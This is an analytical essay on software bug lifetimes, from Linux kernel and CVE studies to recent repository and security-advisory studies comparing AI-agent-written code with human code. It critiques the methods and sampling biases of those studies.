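One of the oldest networking bugs in Qu's data came from a bug fix and lasted 19 years. It was in netfilter, the part of Linux that filters network traffic. In August 2006 Patrick McHardy fixed a deadlock in the code that lists the connections netfilter is tracking. When the list is too long to send at once, the code stops partway, records the entry it has reached and continues from there later. The code adds one to a counter of that entry's users so that the kernel won't delete it, and subtracts one when it moves on.

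McHardy's fix removed one of the subtractions. After that, if the code stopped at the same entry twice in a row, it added two to the counter and subtracted only one. The counter never returned to zero, so the kernel never freed the memory. According to Qu, the code was missing one comparison between the current entry and the remembered one.

Each leak was tiny, and nothing crashed. The clearest symptom appeared when someone shut down a container (an isolated environment for running a program), because the kernel waited forever for the counter to reach zero. Few people ran containers on Linux in 2006, so for years hardly anyone could have seen this symptom. Florian Westphal fixed the bug in August 2025. He had to run a test in a loop for about 20 minutes to reproduce it.

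Developers correct most faulty fixes much sooner. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) found that the gap between an incomplete security fix in Linux and its correction was usually 50 to 200 days. One spelling mistake introduced in a fix lasted 1,564 days and leaked data. The study found that the gaps have shortened since 2005 and concluded that incomplete fixes have become easier to uncover. Truncation would produce the same trend, because a bad fix from last year cannot yet have a four-year gap.

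### How the sample changes the answer

Qu first analyzed only fixes from 2025, which gave a higher mean (2.8 years rather than 2.1) and median (1.0 years rather than 0.7). The mean for networking code was 5.2 years rather than 2.9. Qu considers the 2025 sample biased because that year's fixes included a backlog of very old bugs.

But the full history is biased in the other direction. Suppose a project introduces 100 bugs at the start of every year, and developers fix half of them after one year and the other half after ten. The true mean lifetime is 5.5 years. In year 20 they fix 50 bugs of each kind, so the mean for that year's fixes is correct. Over all 20 years, however, they fix 1,000 short-lived bugs and only 550 long-lived ones, because no long-lived bug is fixed in the first nine years. The mean over the full history is therefore only 4.2 years.

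The Linux record has this problem because Linus Torvalds imported the existing code into Git as one commit without its history, as Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026) note in *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*. Any older bug is traced back only to that commit, so a bug fixed in 2008 cannot show a lifetime of four years or more. The longest-lived bug in Qu's data, at 20.7 years, was traced to within about a month of the import and is probably older.

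A single year's fixes can also be misleading, because Linux's growth adds young bugs to every year's total and a new search tool can turn up many old ones at once. A mean of somewhere between two and three years is about as precise an estimate as these data allow, and it covers only bugs that someone eventually found.

Qu also grouped the bugs by the year in which they entered the kernel:

| Year introduced | Bugs recorded | Mean lifetime (years) | Fixed within a year |
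|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,033 | 9.9 | 0% |
| 2014 | 3,991 | 3.9 | 31% |
| 2018 | 11,334 | 1.7 | 54% |
| 2022 | 11,090 | 0.8 | 69% |

Qu warns that the mean falls partly because a bug from 2022 cannot yet be ten years old, but treats the rise in the last column as real progress. Most of that rise is probably an artifact of the data too. The data show no bugs from 2010 fixed within a year, which is hard to believe when Chou and colleagues' survival curve for the 1990s implies that developers fixed 40–50% that quickly. Far more likely, almost nobody used the "Fixes:" tag in 2010 and 2011, so quickly fixed bugs left no trace in the data. The tag must have been in use by 2015, because 31% of the recorded bugs from 2014 have a tagged fix within a year.

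The 69% for 2022 is too high for a different reason. It represents about 7,650 of the 11,090 bugs from that year found so far. If another 5,000 turn up later, the share will fall to 48%. There has probably been some real improvement, since kernel developers gained a powerful fuzzer, Syzkaller, in 2015 and better tools for detecting memory errors, but we can't tell from these data how much.

Agent-attributed code is very recent, so a fair comparison needs human-written code of the same age, preferably from the same projects, and should count the bugs found in each group by a given age.

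### Security flaws

Security flaws are better documented than most bugs because public databases list them under identifiers called CVE numbers. Published estimates of their lifetimes are often around four years, but the studies use different start and end points.

GitHub's *Securing the world's software* (2021) is one of the few sources that separate latency from fix lag. It estimated from 2020 data that a flaw in an open-source package typically goes undetected for 218 weeks, and that a fix then takes 4.4 weeks. GitHub acknowledges in a footnote that the first figure "likely skews long". Advisories often say that a flaw affects "version X and before", and GitHub counted all those versions even though the flaw was often introduced well after the earliest one. Even if latency were a quarter of the estimate, it would still be about twelve times the fix lag.

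Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021), in *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, checked such advisories by hand and found the wording almost always wrong, so they avoided projects that regularly used it. They still found a median of 1,527 days (218 weeks) for 201 flaws in three cryptographic libraries. Medians for individual libraries ranged from 1.65 to 12.43 years. They counted from the release of the first affected version, rather than from when the faulty code was written, because they wanted to know how long attackers could have used the flaw.

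*Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (Farhang, Kirdan and colleagues, 2019) traced 549 Android flaws with SZZ. The mean lifetime was 883 days when measured from the newest line that each fix deleted, and 1,350 days when measured from the oldest. Some flaws appeared older than Android itself because SZZ also traces irrelevant lines such as comments. Each lifetime ended when Google published the patch, on average two months after the last change to the code.

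They had to leave out fixes that only add lines. This may be a large omission, because *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* found that developers mostly remove flaws by adding code, often to check inputs. In that study, half of the flaws went unfixed for more than a year.

Estimates also depend on how a study averages. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) examined 11 open-source projects. Flaws lasted about four years on average, according to TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22*, but about two in the browser Chromium and seven in the cryptographic library OpenSSL. A 2017 study by Li and Paxson, cited in *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023), gives only 438 days. That figure is the median of the projects' medians, so a small library counts as much as a huge one. Li and Paxson also found that bugs unrelated to security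 lasted longer than security flaws, so the four-year figures do not prove that security flaws are unusually hard to find.

Two survival studies of CVEs report very different medians, 34 days and 5.4 years. The shorter figure comes from *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2023), which measured fix lag from a flaw's first public mention and excluded fixes that came more than a year after publication.

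The longer figure, 5.4 years, comes from the kernel study by Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, who counted from the commit that introduced each flaw. They analysed 6,464 CVEs across six long-term versions of Linux, which volunteers and companies maintain for years by copying fixes back from the main version, so the figure includes the delay in copying. The study also counts a flaw once for each kernel version it affects, which produced 32,857 observations and gives more weight to old flaws, since they tend to be in more versions.

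Median lifetimes ranged from 3.0 years in the newest long-term version to 7.3 years in the oldest. The researchers conclude that fixes reach newer kernels sooner, and recommend upgrading. That may be good advice, but much of the gap could arise even if every version received each fix on the same day, because the oldest version, 5.4, came out in 2019 and contains few flaws introduced since then, while the newest contains both old and recent flaws.

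### What predicts a long life

Errors that appear only under rare conditions last longest. Race conditions have the longest lifetimes in Qu's table, and the netfilter leak took 20 minutes of deliberate effort to trigger. *Security Fix Dynamics* (2026) finds that old kernel bugs do not need larger fixes than young ones, and suggests that an old bug may be in code that rarely runs. Many AI-introduced errors could be of this kind, because an omitted edge case does no harm until it occurs.

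Silent errors also last longer than errors that stop the program. The median life of a memory leak in Qu's data was 1.4 years, about twice that of a null dereference, which usually causes a crash, or a deadlock, which causes a freeze. A follow-up article, *Who Writes the Bugs?* (2026), reports a mean life of 4.5 years for bugs that let private information leak out of the kernel, though there were only 71 of them. A memory leak leaves some measurable sign, such as memory running out, but an error that omits some customers from a report may leave none.

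Weak testing probably helps bugs survive longer, but none of these studies measured its effect directly. Qu attributes the short lives of graphics and BPF bugs to heavy fuzzing, and the long lives of CAN and SCTP bugs to a lack of it. The age of the code could explain part of the difference, since modern BPF dates only from about 2014 and cannot contain 15-year-old bugs. Some errors are also easier to search for. In the 2001 study, variables too large for the kernel's small working memory had a median life of 0.29 years, compared with 2.26 years for a type of error that can freeze the machine. Chou and colleagues suggest that a developer who knows of one oversized variable can find others like it with a text search.

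A flaw's severity is a poor predictor of how long it goes undetected, so a team can't count on finding its worst errors first. In the long-term kernels, flaws rated critical had a median life of 2,115 days, compared with 1,562 days for those rated low. Farhang and colleagues found no significant difference by severity in Android, although GitHub found that critical flaws were detected sooner. Kernel severity scores are so uniform that they may be a poor measure of real danger.

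Bugs probably also last longer in code that few people read. Bugs fixed by the person who wrote them lasted an average of 0.88 years, against 2.59 years for bugs fixed by someone else, and Qu concludes that bugs are fixed sooner when code keeps the same owner. Part of this gap must come from timing, because authors are most likely to be working on the code in the months after they write it, and many have moved on by the time an old bug turns up. But Qu's explanation is plausible, since an author knows what the code was meant to do. The person who submits agent-written code may never have known it that well.

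## AI-written code tracked in public repositories

Several research groups have followed AI-written code in public repositories after projects accepted it, and their results seem to conflict. Code from AI agents lasts at least as long as human-written code before anyone edits it, yet agents' pull requests need a bug fix within a month more often than people's do. Much of the conflict arises because the studies counted different events, such as edited lines, reverted commits, bug fixes or static-analysis warnings. None of these events shows when someone first recognised an error, so none of the studies directly measures how long errors go undetected. Most of the code dates from 2025 and early 2026 and comes from weaker agents than those in use now.

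### Identifying AI-written code

Version control records who submitted a change but not whether AI wrote it, so researchers have to look for traces that AI tools leave. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace: commits from a tool's own account, signatures in commit messages, tags added to authors' names, and settings files for a particular tool. In data up to late 2025, it found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Only 28,154 of these (3.3%) came from the tool's own account, the trace most studies of adoption rely on. By December 2024, 92,276 projects contained a GitHub Copilot settings file, but Copilot had left a trace in fewer than 0.5% of commits.

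Searching pull requests instead of commits turns up a different mix of agents and work. The main source of pull requests is AIDev, a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five agents. OpenAI's Codex accounts for 814,522 of them and Claude Code for only 5,137. Khosravani and Mockus, however, found only 843 Codex commits, because projects tend to merge its work in a way that erases the agent's name from the history. New features made up 45% of the pull requests from the agent Devin but only 21% of the commits it made directly, while bug fixes made up 27% of its pull requests and 46% of its direct commits. Two studies could therefore disagree because one followed features written by Codex and the other followed repairs made by Claude Code.

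The traces used to identify AI-written code are sometimes wrong. When Khosravani and Mockus checked samples by hand, 75% of the matches on message signatures were correct in the 2025 data and 90.5% in the 2026 data. Some of the false matches on names were people called Claude. Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. Agents made all the substantive changes in 67%, people made them all in 6%, and both made some in 22%. The rest were unclear.

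Code classed as human-written is harder to check, because a developer can use AI and leave no trace. If some of it is AI-written, a true difference between the groups will look smaller than it is. A finding of no difference is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and it will get weaker as more developers use AI tools.

### Warnings that disappear

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tracked the errors themselves. They collected 302,579 commits with an explicit trace of one of five AI assistants, from 6,299 GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks). They ran static analysis on the changed files before and after each commit, and counted any new warning on a changed line as an issue that the commit introduced. To see whether each issue remained, they analysed the latest version of the repository and looked for the same warning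 in similar surrounding code.

They found 484,366 issues, all from 9.1% of the commits. Of the issues, 89.3% were code smells, typically things like unused variables, which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. Another 6.0% were correctness issues and 4.7% were security issues. Of the 28,931 correctness issues, 23,856 were undefined variables or references. The correctness issues came from only 1,650 commits, an average of about 17.5 per commit, so many of them probably had a common cause.

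One of these correctness issues was in firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages. Devin added a line that passed a variable called `cache` without defining it. Python doesn't check for this until it runs the line, so the program failed only when someone used that feature. The maintainer removed the argument 42 days after Devin added it, a period that includes both detection latency and fix lag. A static checker could have flagged the error on the first day.

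Other issues had very different lifetimes. In ArchiveBox, a program for saving copies of web pages, Claude Code wrote an error handler that silently ignored any failure to load a data file. Developers fixed it within hours, in a commit that responded to comments from an AI review tool. But in December 2024, Devin added a web request with no time limit to a search tool, and the request still had no limit when the study ended.

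Overly broad error handlers like the one in ArchiveBox were the most common issue, with 41,374 cases. Liu and colleagues class them as code smells, but they deserve more attention than an unused variable because a handler that catches every failure and lets the program continue can turn a crash into a silent error. This can make other errors take longer to detect.

Of the 464,900 issues that the researchers could track, 22.7% were still present in the latest version:

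| Time since introduction | Issues tracked | Still present | Share still present |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 4,893 | 22.8% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 17,307 | 19.4% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 31,492 | 28.2% |
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 51,672 | 21.3% |
| All | 464,900 | 105,364 | 22.7% |

The share of issues left is about the same after nine months as in the first three. If developers removed issues at a steady rate, the oldest group would have the smallest share left. This could mean that most issues that ever disappear do so within weeks, and that the rest tend to stay. But each row contains different code, from different projects and versions of the tools, so the table doesn't track one set of issues over time.

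The method also makes a fair number of mistakes. Two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand and judged that 85 were real. The method had correctly classified 84 of the 99 as present or gone. Its published error rates imply that it had classed 45 of the 99 as still present, twice the rate in the full dataset. The 99 issues came from commits the researchers had already checked by hand, so they may not be typical. Still, the gap suggests that the survival rate depends heavily on the choice of commits. A few commits with thousands of short-lived warnings could be lowering the overall rate.

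The 22.7% figure is weak evidence about detection, because a warning can disappear without anyone noticing it. If someone deletes or rewrites the whole file for another reason, the method counts the issue as resolved. The researchers also collected commits from every branch of a repository but looked for surviving issues only in its latest version, so some of the "resolved" issues may have been in drafts that never reached the main code. Developers may also know about a remaining issue and not think it worth fixing, which is likely for many code smells.

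The study has no human comparison group because Liu and colleagues could not reliably identify code written without AI, so the figure also does not show that AI-written code is worse than human-written code. The AI commits in the study removed slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 versus 432,748), but introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed.

### How long lines last

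The worry that AI-written code is short-lived goes back to GitClear, a code analysis company. It examined about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 and reported that "churn", the share of lines that developers revert or update within two weeks of writing them, was rising as AI assistants spread. But this correlation doesn't show that developers are rewriting the AI-written lines in particular, and the data predate coding agents.

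Rahman and colleagues tested the idea by tracking each of the 648,959 lines added by 2,794 merged pull requests from 215 repositories in AIDev. About half of the pull requests came from agents and half from people. A line counted as surviving until a later commit changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025. Every line had at least five months of follow-up, and they compared agent-attributed lines only with human lines in the same repository.

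By the end of 2025, developers or agents had modified 28.0% of agent-attributed lines, compared with 34.5% of human lines (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93). There was no overall difference in the first two weeks, the period GitClear used. The difference appeared later, and after 90 days the hazard ratio was 0.65.

These figures weight every pull request equally, regardless of length. Weighting every line equally instead gives a ratio of 0.91, with an interval of 0.69 to 1.20, so the difference is no longer statistically significant. This is because a few enormous pull requests dominate the line count, including one that contains 41.6% of all the lines from Devin. Weighting pull requests equally describes the typical pull request, which is more relevant to a reviewer deciding how closely to read the next one. Someone responsible for the whole codebase may care more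 about the typical line, but the per-line result is too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

The ratio also varied by agent, from 0.69 for Codex and 0.75 for Copilot to 0.96 for Devin, which is indistinguishable from human code. Timing might partly explain the low ratios for Copilot and Codex. The median pull request from these and other assistants that developers supervise arrived on 18 June 2025, compared with 9 April for human ones, so their follow-up covers later months, when the projects may have been less busy. Among code merged in the same repository and month, the ratio for these assistants was 0.96, but the interval was wide because few months had both kinds of code.

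According to *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026), an earlier version of this study found that people modify agent code less often, but that the changes are more often bug fixes. The study's current version, from November 2026, supports only a weaker form of the first claim and provides no clear evidence for the second.

### Better code or less-examined code

Agent-attributed code may survive longer because it is better or just because it is examined less, and these data fit either explanation. People often return to their own code to extend it or tidy it up, while agents don't unless someone prompts them to. That alone could make human-written lines change more often after 90 days, even if both kinds of code had the same number of errors.

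Rahman and colleagues tried to distinguish the two explanations by examining why lines changed. They reasoned that if agent-attributed code survived only because its defects took longer to surface, a larger share of its eventual changes would be bug fixes. They classified commits by keywords in their messages. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that modified agent-attributed code and 32.5% of those that modified human code. The difference was not statistically significant, and they saw no sign of hidden defects.

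This evidence is weaker than it may seem. If people gave agent-written code half as much attention, they would find half as many bugs but also make half as many other changes, so the share of changes that are bug fixes would stay the same. The share would rise only if people discovered defects while other kinds of change stayed rare, and that may take longer than the study lasted. In the Linux data, the median bug took 0.7 years to fix.

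Sorting commits by keywords can also misclassify many of them. The keyword "auth", which signals security work, also matches the phrase "Co-authored-by" that agents add to their commits. Before the researchers prevented such matches, testing and security work seemed to make up 29.7% of the changes to agent-attributed code and 18.8% of those to human code. With whole-word matching, the figures were 3.9% and 3.5%. The researchers did not check their final classification against human judgments.

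### Fixes within a month

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for bug fixes directly. For each merged pull request in popular repositories, they searched for a later one that merged within 30 days, was labeled a fix and edited at least one of the same files. Two of the researchers judged whether the later pull request repaired something the earlier one had broken in a sample of these pairs, and a language model judged the rest. A researcher then rechecked a sample of the fixes the model had confirmed and found that 90% were correct.

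Of 4,505 pull requests from agents, 22.9% had a possible fix within 30 days, but only 4.5% had a confirmed one. Four-fifths of the apparent fixes were something else, such as a fix for an older bug in the same file. Studies that link bugs to code by file alone may therefore overcount fixes to AI-written code.

The researchers compared agents' pull requests with people's from the same period. Confirmed fixes followed 3.68% of those from agents (74 of 2,012) and 2.34% of those from people (95 of 4,063), a difference of about 13 fixes per 1,000 merged pull requests. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a confidence interval of 1.10 to 2.39.

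A higher rate of early fixes could mean that agents introduce more errors, or that developers find agents' errors sooner. If two groups each introduce five errors, and developers find four from one group within a month but only two from the other, the first group will seem to have introduced twice as many. In the data, about half of the fixes for each group came within the first week, which gives some reason to doubt that developers find agents' errors sooner. But the 30-day window leaves out every error that took longer to find, so the data can't rule that explanation out. The difference in rates is evidence only that agents' work needed more early repair in 2025.

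Of the fixes, 69.6% came from the agent that made the mistake, 27.4% came from people, and the rest came from other agents. Pull request authorship doesn't show who noticed the error, since a person may have reported the bug and then told the agent to fix it.

### Bugs traced back to their authors

SZZ works backward from a bug fix to the change that introduced the bug. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* compares 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people, taken from the same Python repositories and periods. The researchers divided each project's period of agent use into four quarters. In every quarter, SZZ traced bugs to a smaller share of the agents' pull requests than of the human ones. The difference was statistically significant only in the last quarter, and even then it was very small.

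The tracing is inaccurate enough to hide a real difference. In an earlier test that the paper cites, only 39% of the changes this version of SZZ flagged as causing a bug had actually caused it, and SZZ found 67% of the changes that did cause bugs. Suppose these rates also apply to pull requests, and that 10% of human pull requests and 16% of agents' introduce a bug. SZZ would then flag about 17% of the human pull requests and 20.5% of the agents'. Agents would appear to introduce bugs about 20% more often than people when the true figure was 60%, and with roughly 570 pull requests per group in each quarter, the measured difference would often not be statistically significant. The study is reasonable evidence that agents were not far worse than people, but it can't rule out a moderate difference.

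The researchers also found that SZZ traced fewer bugs to agents' pull requests in the second half of the period. They suggest that reviewers had become more experienced or that the agents had improved. Either may be true, but the count would be lower for later pull requests even without these changes, because data collection ended in November 2025 and their bugs had less time to be found and fixed.

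Khosravani and Mockus used two rougher measures on a much larger scale. One was how often developers revert (undo) a commit. Developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. For Aider, another coding agent, the figures were 0.17% and 0.90%. But developers reverted commits by OpenHands, a third agent, more often than human commits (1.38% against 1.03%). A revert is a fairly clear sign that someone disliked a change, though not necessarily because it contained an error. Counting reverts also misses bugs that developers fixed with a new commit instead.

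For the other measure, Khosravani and Mockus looked at the last commit to the same file before each bug fix by a person. If AI commits caused bugs at an average rate, their share of these earlier commits should be about the same as their share of all the project's commits. Claude Code's commits appeared 0.33 times as often as expected, OpenHands's 0.38 times and Aider's 0.56 times. Khosravani and Mockus take this as evidence against the idea that AI commits introduce more defects, but they call it the weakest of their quality measures. Their copy of the repositories lacked between 15% and 46% of the most recent commits, so the last commit they could see was often not the actual last one before the fix.

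A more basic problem is that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted only fixes by people, while agents seem to repair most of their own bugs. Suppose agents and people each make half of a project's commits and each introduce 50 bugs. Agents fix 35 of their own bugs, and people fix the other 15 along with 45 of the bugs that people introduced. Of the 60 fixes by people, 15 (25%) follow an agent's commit. That is half the 50% expected by chance, even though both groups introduced the same number of bugs. The study mostly covered other agents, so these shares may not carry over exactly, but the effect could account for much of the result.

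### Errors that appear when someone builds on the code

Some weaknesses in code do no harm until another developer or agent tries to extend it. Repository records rarely capture these, because the failure seems to belong to the later change. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, studied them in a controlled experiment. They started with 1,377 programming tasks from real projects, each with a known solution and tests. The experiment had three steps:

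1. Remove the bodies of the functions that the task will later require someone to change.
2. Have an agent rewrite those functions, and keep only versions that pass the project's existing tests without already solving the task.
3. Give an agent the original task twice, once with the human version of the functions and once with the agent's version.

Both versions passed the same tests at the start, so any consistent difference in the final step should come from how the code was written. Across four models and four sets of tasks, the agent did worse on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations, better in three and the same in one. GLM 4.7 had the largest drop, from a 45.2% success rate to 32.0%, on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of larger changes to professional software. Some of these comparisons are shaky because one set had only 16 tasks usable for every model, and each agent made one attempt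 per task.

The usual measures of messy code, such as how many branches a function has, mostly failed to explain the difference. The best predictors were small changes in how the code checked its input and handled errors. This fits with the broad error handlers that Liu and colleagues often found. A function that accepts bad input or hides a failure can pass every existing test and then cause a problem in somebody else's work months later.

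The experiment may exaggerate the effect. The human-written functions come from public projects, and the models may have seen them in training, which would make those functions easier for the models to build on. The experiment also shows only how agents cope with agent-written code, not how people do, because testing people would have meant recruiting many developers.

### What each study counts

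The results conflict much less when set beside the events they refer to:

| Study | Event | AI-written code | Human-written code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Warning gone from the latest version | 77.3% of issues | Not measured |
| Rahman and colleagues | Line changed or deleted by the end of 2025 | 28.0% of lines | 34.5% of lines |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Confirmed bug fix within 30 days | 3.68% of pull requests | 2.34% of pull requests |
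| *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* | SZZ traces a bug to the pull request | Slightly lower share | Slightly higher share |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Revert of a commit | 1.1% (Claude Code) | 1.6% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Fix by a person right after an AI commit to the file | 0.33–0.56 times the rate expected by chance | Not reported separately |
| Patel, Hou and colleagues | Failure of the next task | Up to 13.1 percentage points more often | Baseline |

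Agents' pull requests can need more early fixes than human ones even though their lines last longer, because bug fixes are a small part of all editing. A fix may change three lines in a pull request of 300. If fewer than 4% of pull requests need a fix in the first month, those fixes hardly affect how many lines have changed by the end of the year. People seem to edit human-written code more for other reasons, such as adding features.

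Other studies that follow lines or files also have mixed results. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 182 repositories by Xia and Miller, who found no significant difference in how long lines written by agents and by people last, but more bug fixing in the agents' code. Rahman and colleagues also cite Kraishan, who found that no agent's work needed more follow-up commits than people's, although developers reverted Devin's pull requests more often.

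The repository studies could all miss the same ordinary error in AI-written code. Suppose an agent writes a function that calculates refunds and omits the case where a customer paid with a gift card. Static analysis raises no warning. A customer complains on day 45, and a developer asks the agent to fix the error, which it does by adding four lines and deleting none. The original lines are unchanged, so they still count as surviving, and SZZ has no deleted line to trace. The fix came after the 30-day window, nobody reverted the commit, and the fix isn't counted among those by people because an agent wrote it. The customer's complaint is the only record of when anyone noticed the error.

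Repository studies would come closer to measuring latency if they linked each confirmed fix to the first report of the bug and followed AI-written and human-written code of the same age for several years. Many projects have these bug reports, but several years of follow-up data are not yet available.

### Predicting which code will change

Rahman and colleagues tested whether they could predict, when a pull request merged, which agent-written files someone would later modify. A model that used only a file's size and how often it had changed in the previous three months ranked a file that was later modified above one that wasn't 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Models that used the words in the code itself managed only about 70%. Such predictions could help a team that can't review everything again choose which code to check.

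Predicting which lines would change was much harder. When the researchers picked the most suspicious tenth of the lines in each file, 36.7% of them later changed, compared with 30.1% of lines picked at random. Picking the longest lines did better, at 39.7%. The models were also barely better than chance at predicting when a file would change.

The number of commits in a pull request may be a better warning sign for bugs. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that an agent's pull request had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix within 30 days if it had ten times as many commits as another agent pull request in the same repository with the same number of files. Many commits often mean that the agent or its reviewers had trouble getting the change right. The pattern did not appear when the researchers pooled all the repositories, probably because projects differ widely in how they use commits.

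These predictors help find code that will soon change or need a fix, but not necessarily errors that will last. Somebody is likely to notice the mistakes in a file that people edit every week, whereas the oldest Linux bugs were mostly in code that people rarely ran or tested. A team that spends all its review time on its busiest files could therefore miss the errors that go undetected the longest.

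## Security advisories on flaws that AI wrote and flaws that AI found

Security advisories can help establish when people learned of an error, which the repository studies mostly couldn't show. AI tools introduce some of the flaws these advisories report, and they find others.

### What the records contain

A security advisory is a public notice that a product has a flaw. It usually lists the affected versions and the version that fixes the flaw. Most flaws also get a CVE record. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) explains how these records are created. An authorised organisation, often the vendor, reserves a CVE number when it accepts a report or confirms a flaw. It publishes the record later, usually with a fix. The record includes the reservation and publication dates, the affected products, links to advisories and sometimes the finder's name. The US National Vulnerability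 Database adds a severity score and the type of weakness.

GitHub runs a separate advisory database for open-source packages. Its staff review advisories and match them to package versions. Reviewed advisories trigger automatic alerts to projects that use those packages.

| Event | Best public trace | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw enters the code | Earliest affected version | Often missing or too early |
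| Someone recognises it | Date the CVE number was reserved | The vendor may have known for weeks |
| The vendor fixes it | Linked commit or patched version | Many records have no link to a commit |
| The public learns of it | Publication date | A public fix may give it away sooner |
| Users of a package get an alert | GitHub's review date | Covers only open-source packages |

Security advisories are fairly good for timing what happens after someone recognises a flaw. To measure how long the flaw went undetected, someone also has to trace the date of the change that introduced it.

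### Counting the flaws that AI tools wrote

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* does this tracing for flaws that AI coding tools introduced. The name comes from "vibe coding", which means describing a program in words and accepting the generated code without reading it closely. The Vibe Security Radar method page describes roughly these steps:

1. Collect advisories published since May 2025 from public databases, and look for the commit that fixed each flaw.
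2. Use Git's blame command, as SZZ does, to trace the fixed lines back to the commit that introduced them.
3. Check that commit for the signature of an AI tool, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address.
4. Have a language model work out from the fix what the flaw was, then judge whether the signed commit caused it.

By 20 March 2026 the team had confirmed 74 cases among 43,849 advisories, according to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* rates 14 of them critical and 25 high-severity. About 18 of the 74 date from 2025. For 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* lists 6 in January, 15 in February and 35 in March. By 24 March the dashboard showed 78 cases among 46,831 advisories.

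The true number is almost certainly higher. Copilot's inline suggestions leave no signature, and some developers remove signatures. The team can't trace flaws in closed-source products or flaws whose fix isn't public. Blame also can't trace a flaw when the fix only adds lines, which is a serious gap here. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, gives the example of an agent that builds something without authentication. A developer might well fix that just by adding a check.

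Some AI-introduced flaws are outside the program's own code. *VibeGuard* (2026) discusses a leak involving Claude Code in which the mistake was in the packaging configuration and every line of application code was correct.

Some of the cases Georgia Tech SSLab has confirmed may be wrong, so calling its count a "strict lower bound" is a slight overstatement. The project estimates the precision of its first screening step at about 80%. A second model then checks whether AI-written code helped cause the flaw, a looser test than whether it introduced the flaw.

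Zhao estimates that the real total is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases. The estimate relies on projects like OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent with more than 300 advisories. Its developers used vibe coding heavily but removed most of the signatures, so the team can confirm only about 20 cases there. Even if AI tools wrote every flaw in OpenClaw, the multiplier there would be about 15. The project was chosen because its signatures are missing, so the multiplier for open source as a whole could be much smaller.

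Zhao also told The Register that the low count must come from blind spots. Claude Code alone appears in more than 4% of public commits, so if AI tools had caused only 74 of about 50,000 flaws, their code would be orders of magnitude safer than human code.

That comparison leaves out how many flaws the team could trace and when those flaws entered the code. Georgia Tech SSLab's dashboard shows that only 24% of the advisories came with a fix, so the team could trace at most about 11,200 flaws, and 78 cases are 0.7% of those. And since security flaws typically last for years, most of the flaws disclosed in 2025 and early 2026 were probably in the code before agents were in wide use. If a tenth of the 11,200 entered after that, AI tools wrote 4% of the new code, and AI-written code was as safe as human code, the team should find about 45 cases. The one-tenth is a guess, but the estimate shows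 that the count could be low even without very safe AI code or a huge number of hidden cases.

### Why the count is growing

More AI-written code probably explains part of the rise from 6 cases to 35 in two months, but the count would rise for a while even if AI tools introduced flaws at a constant rate. Suppose agents start adding 24 flaws a month, and developers find one flaw from each monthly batch in each of the next 24 months. Developers would find one flaw in the first month after the start, two in the second and ten in the tenth, so disclosures would grow tenfold even though agents add flaws at the same rate.

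That kind of build-up is gradual, so it can't explain a near-sixfold rise by itself. A change of tools could also contribute. Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 35 cases in March, and according to Zhao it always leaves a signature. If developers moved from Copilot's unsigned suggestions to Claude Code, the count would rise even with no additional flaws. Better tracing could also contribute to the rise, but only if the team applied it more thoroughly to recent advisories than to old ones.

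The total number of advisories also jumped. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal et al., 2026) counts at most 422 reviewed GitHub advisories in any month of 2025, but 1,366 to 1,704 a month from March to July 2026. If people were searching all code harder, they would find more AI-written flaws even if those flaws remained a constant share of the total. The growth in the radar's count is therefore poor evidence that AI-written code is getting worse.

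### Only short latencies so far

The radar covers flaws disclosed since May 2025, regardless of when they were introduced. Signed commits from coding agents were rare before 2025, however, so a case disclosed by March 2026 can have gone undetected for little more than a year. If some AI-written flaws take four years to find, as many human-written ones did, those introduced in 2025 will appear in the records around 2029.

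Even flaws that were found quickly are hard to date. The best candidate on the dashboard is CVE-2026-31998, an access control flaw in OpenClaw that the radar attributes to Claude Code. It affects only versions 2026.2.22 and 2026.2.23. If those numbers are release dates, as they appear to be, users first received the flaw on 22 February. The record was public by 24 March, so the flaw was disclosed at most 30 days after release. It must have been detected sooner still if the vendor fixed it in the next release, though the commit that introduced it may be somewhat older than the release.

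The records of the other four OpenClaw flaws listed near it list the affected versions only as those "prior to" a certain release. They don't give the first affected version, which is the same problem that made GitHub's older estimate of flaw lifetimes too long.

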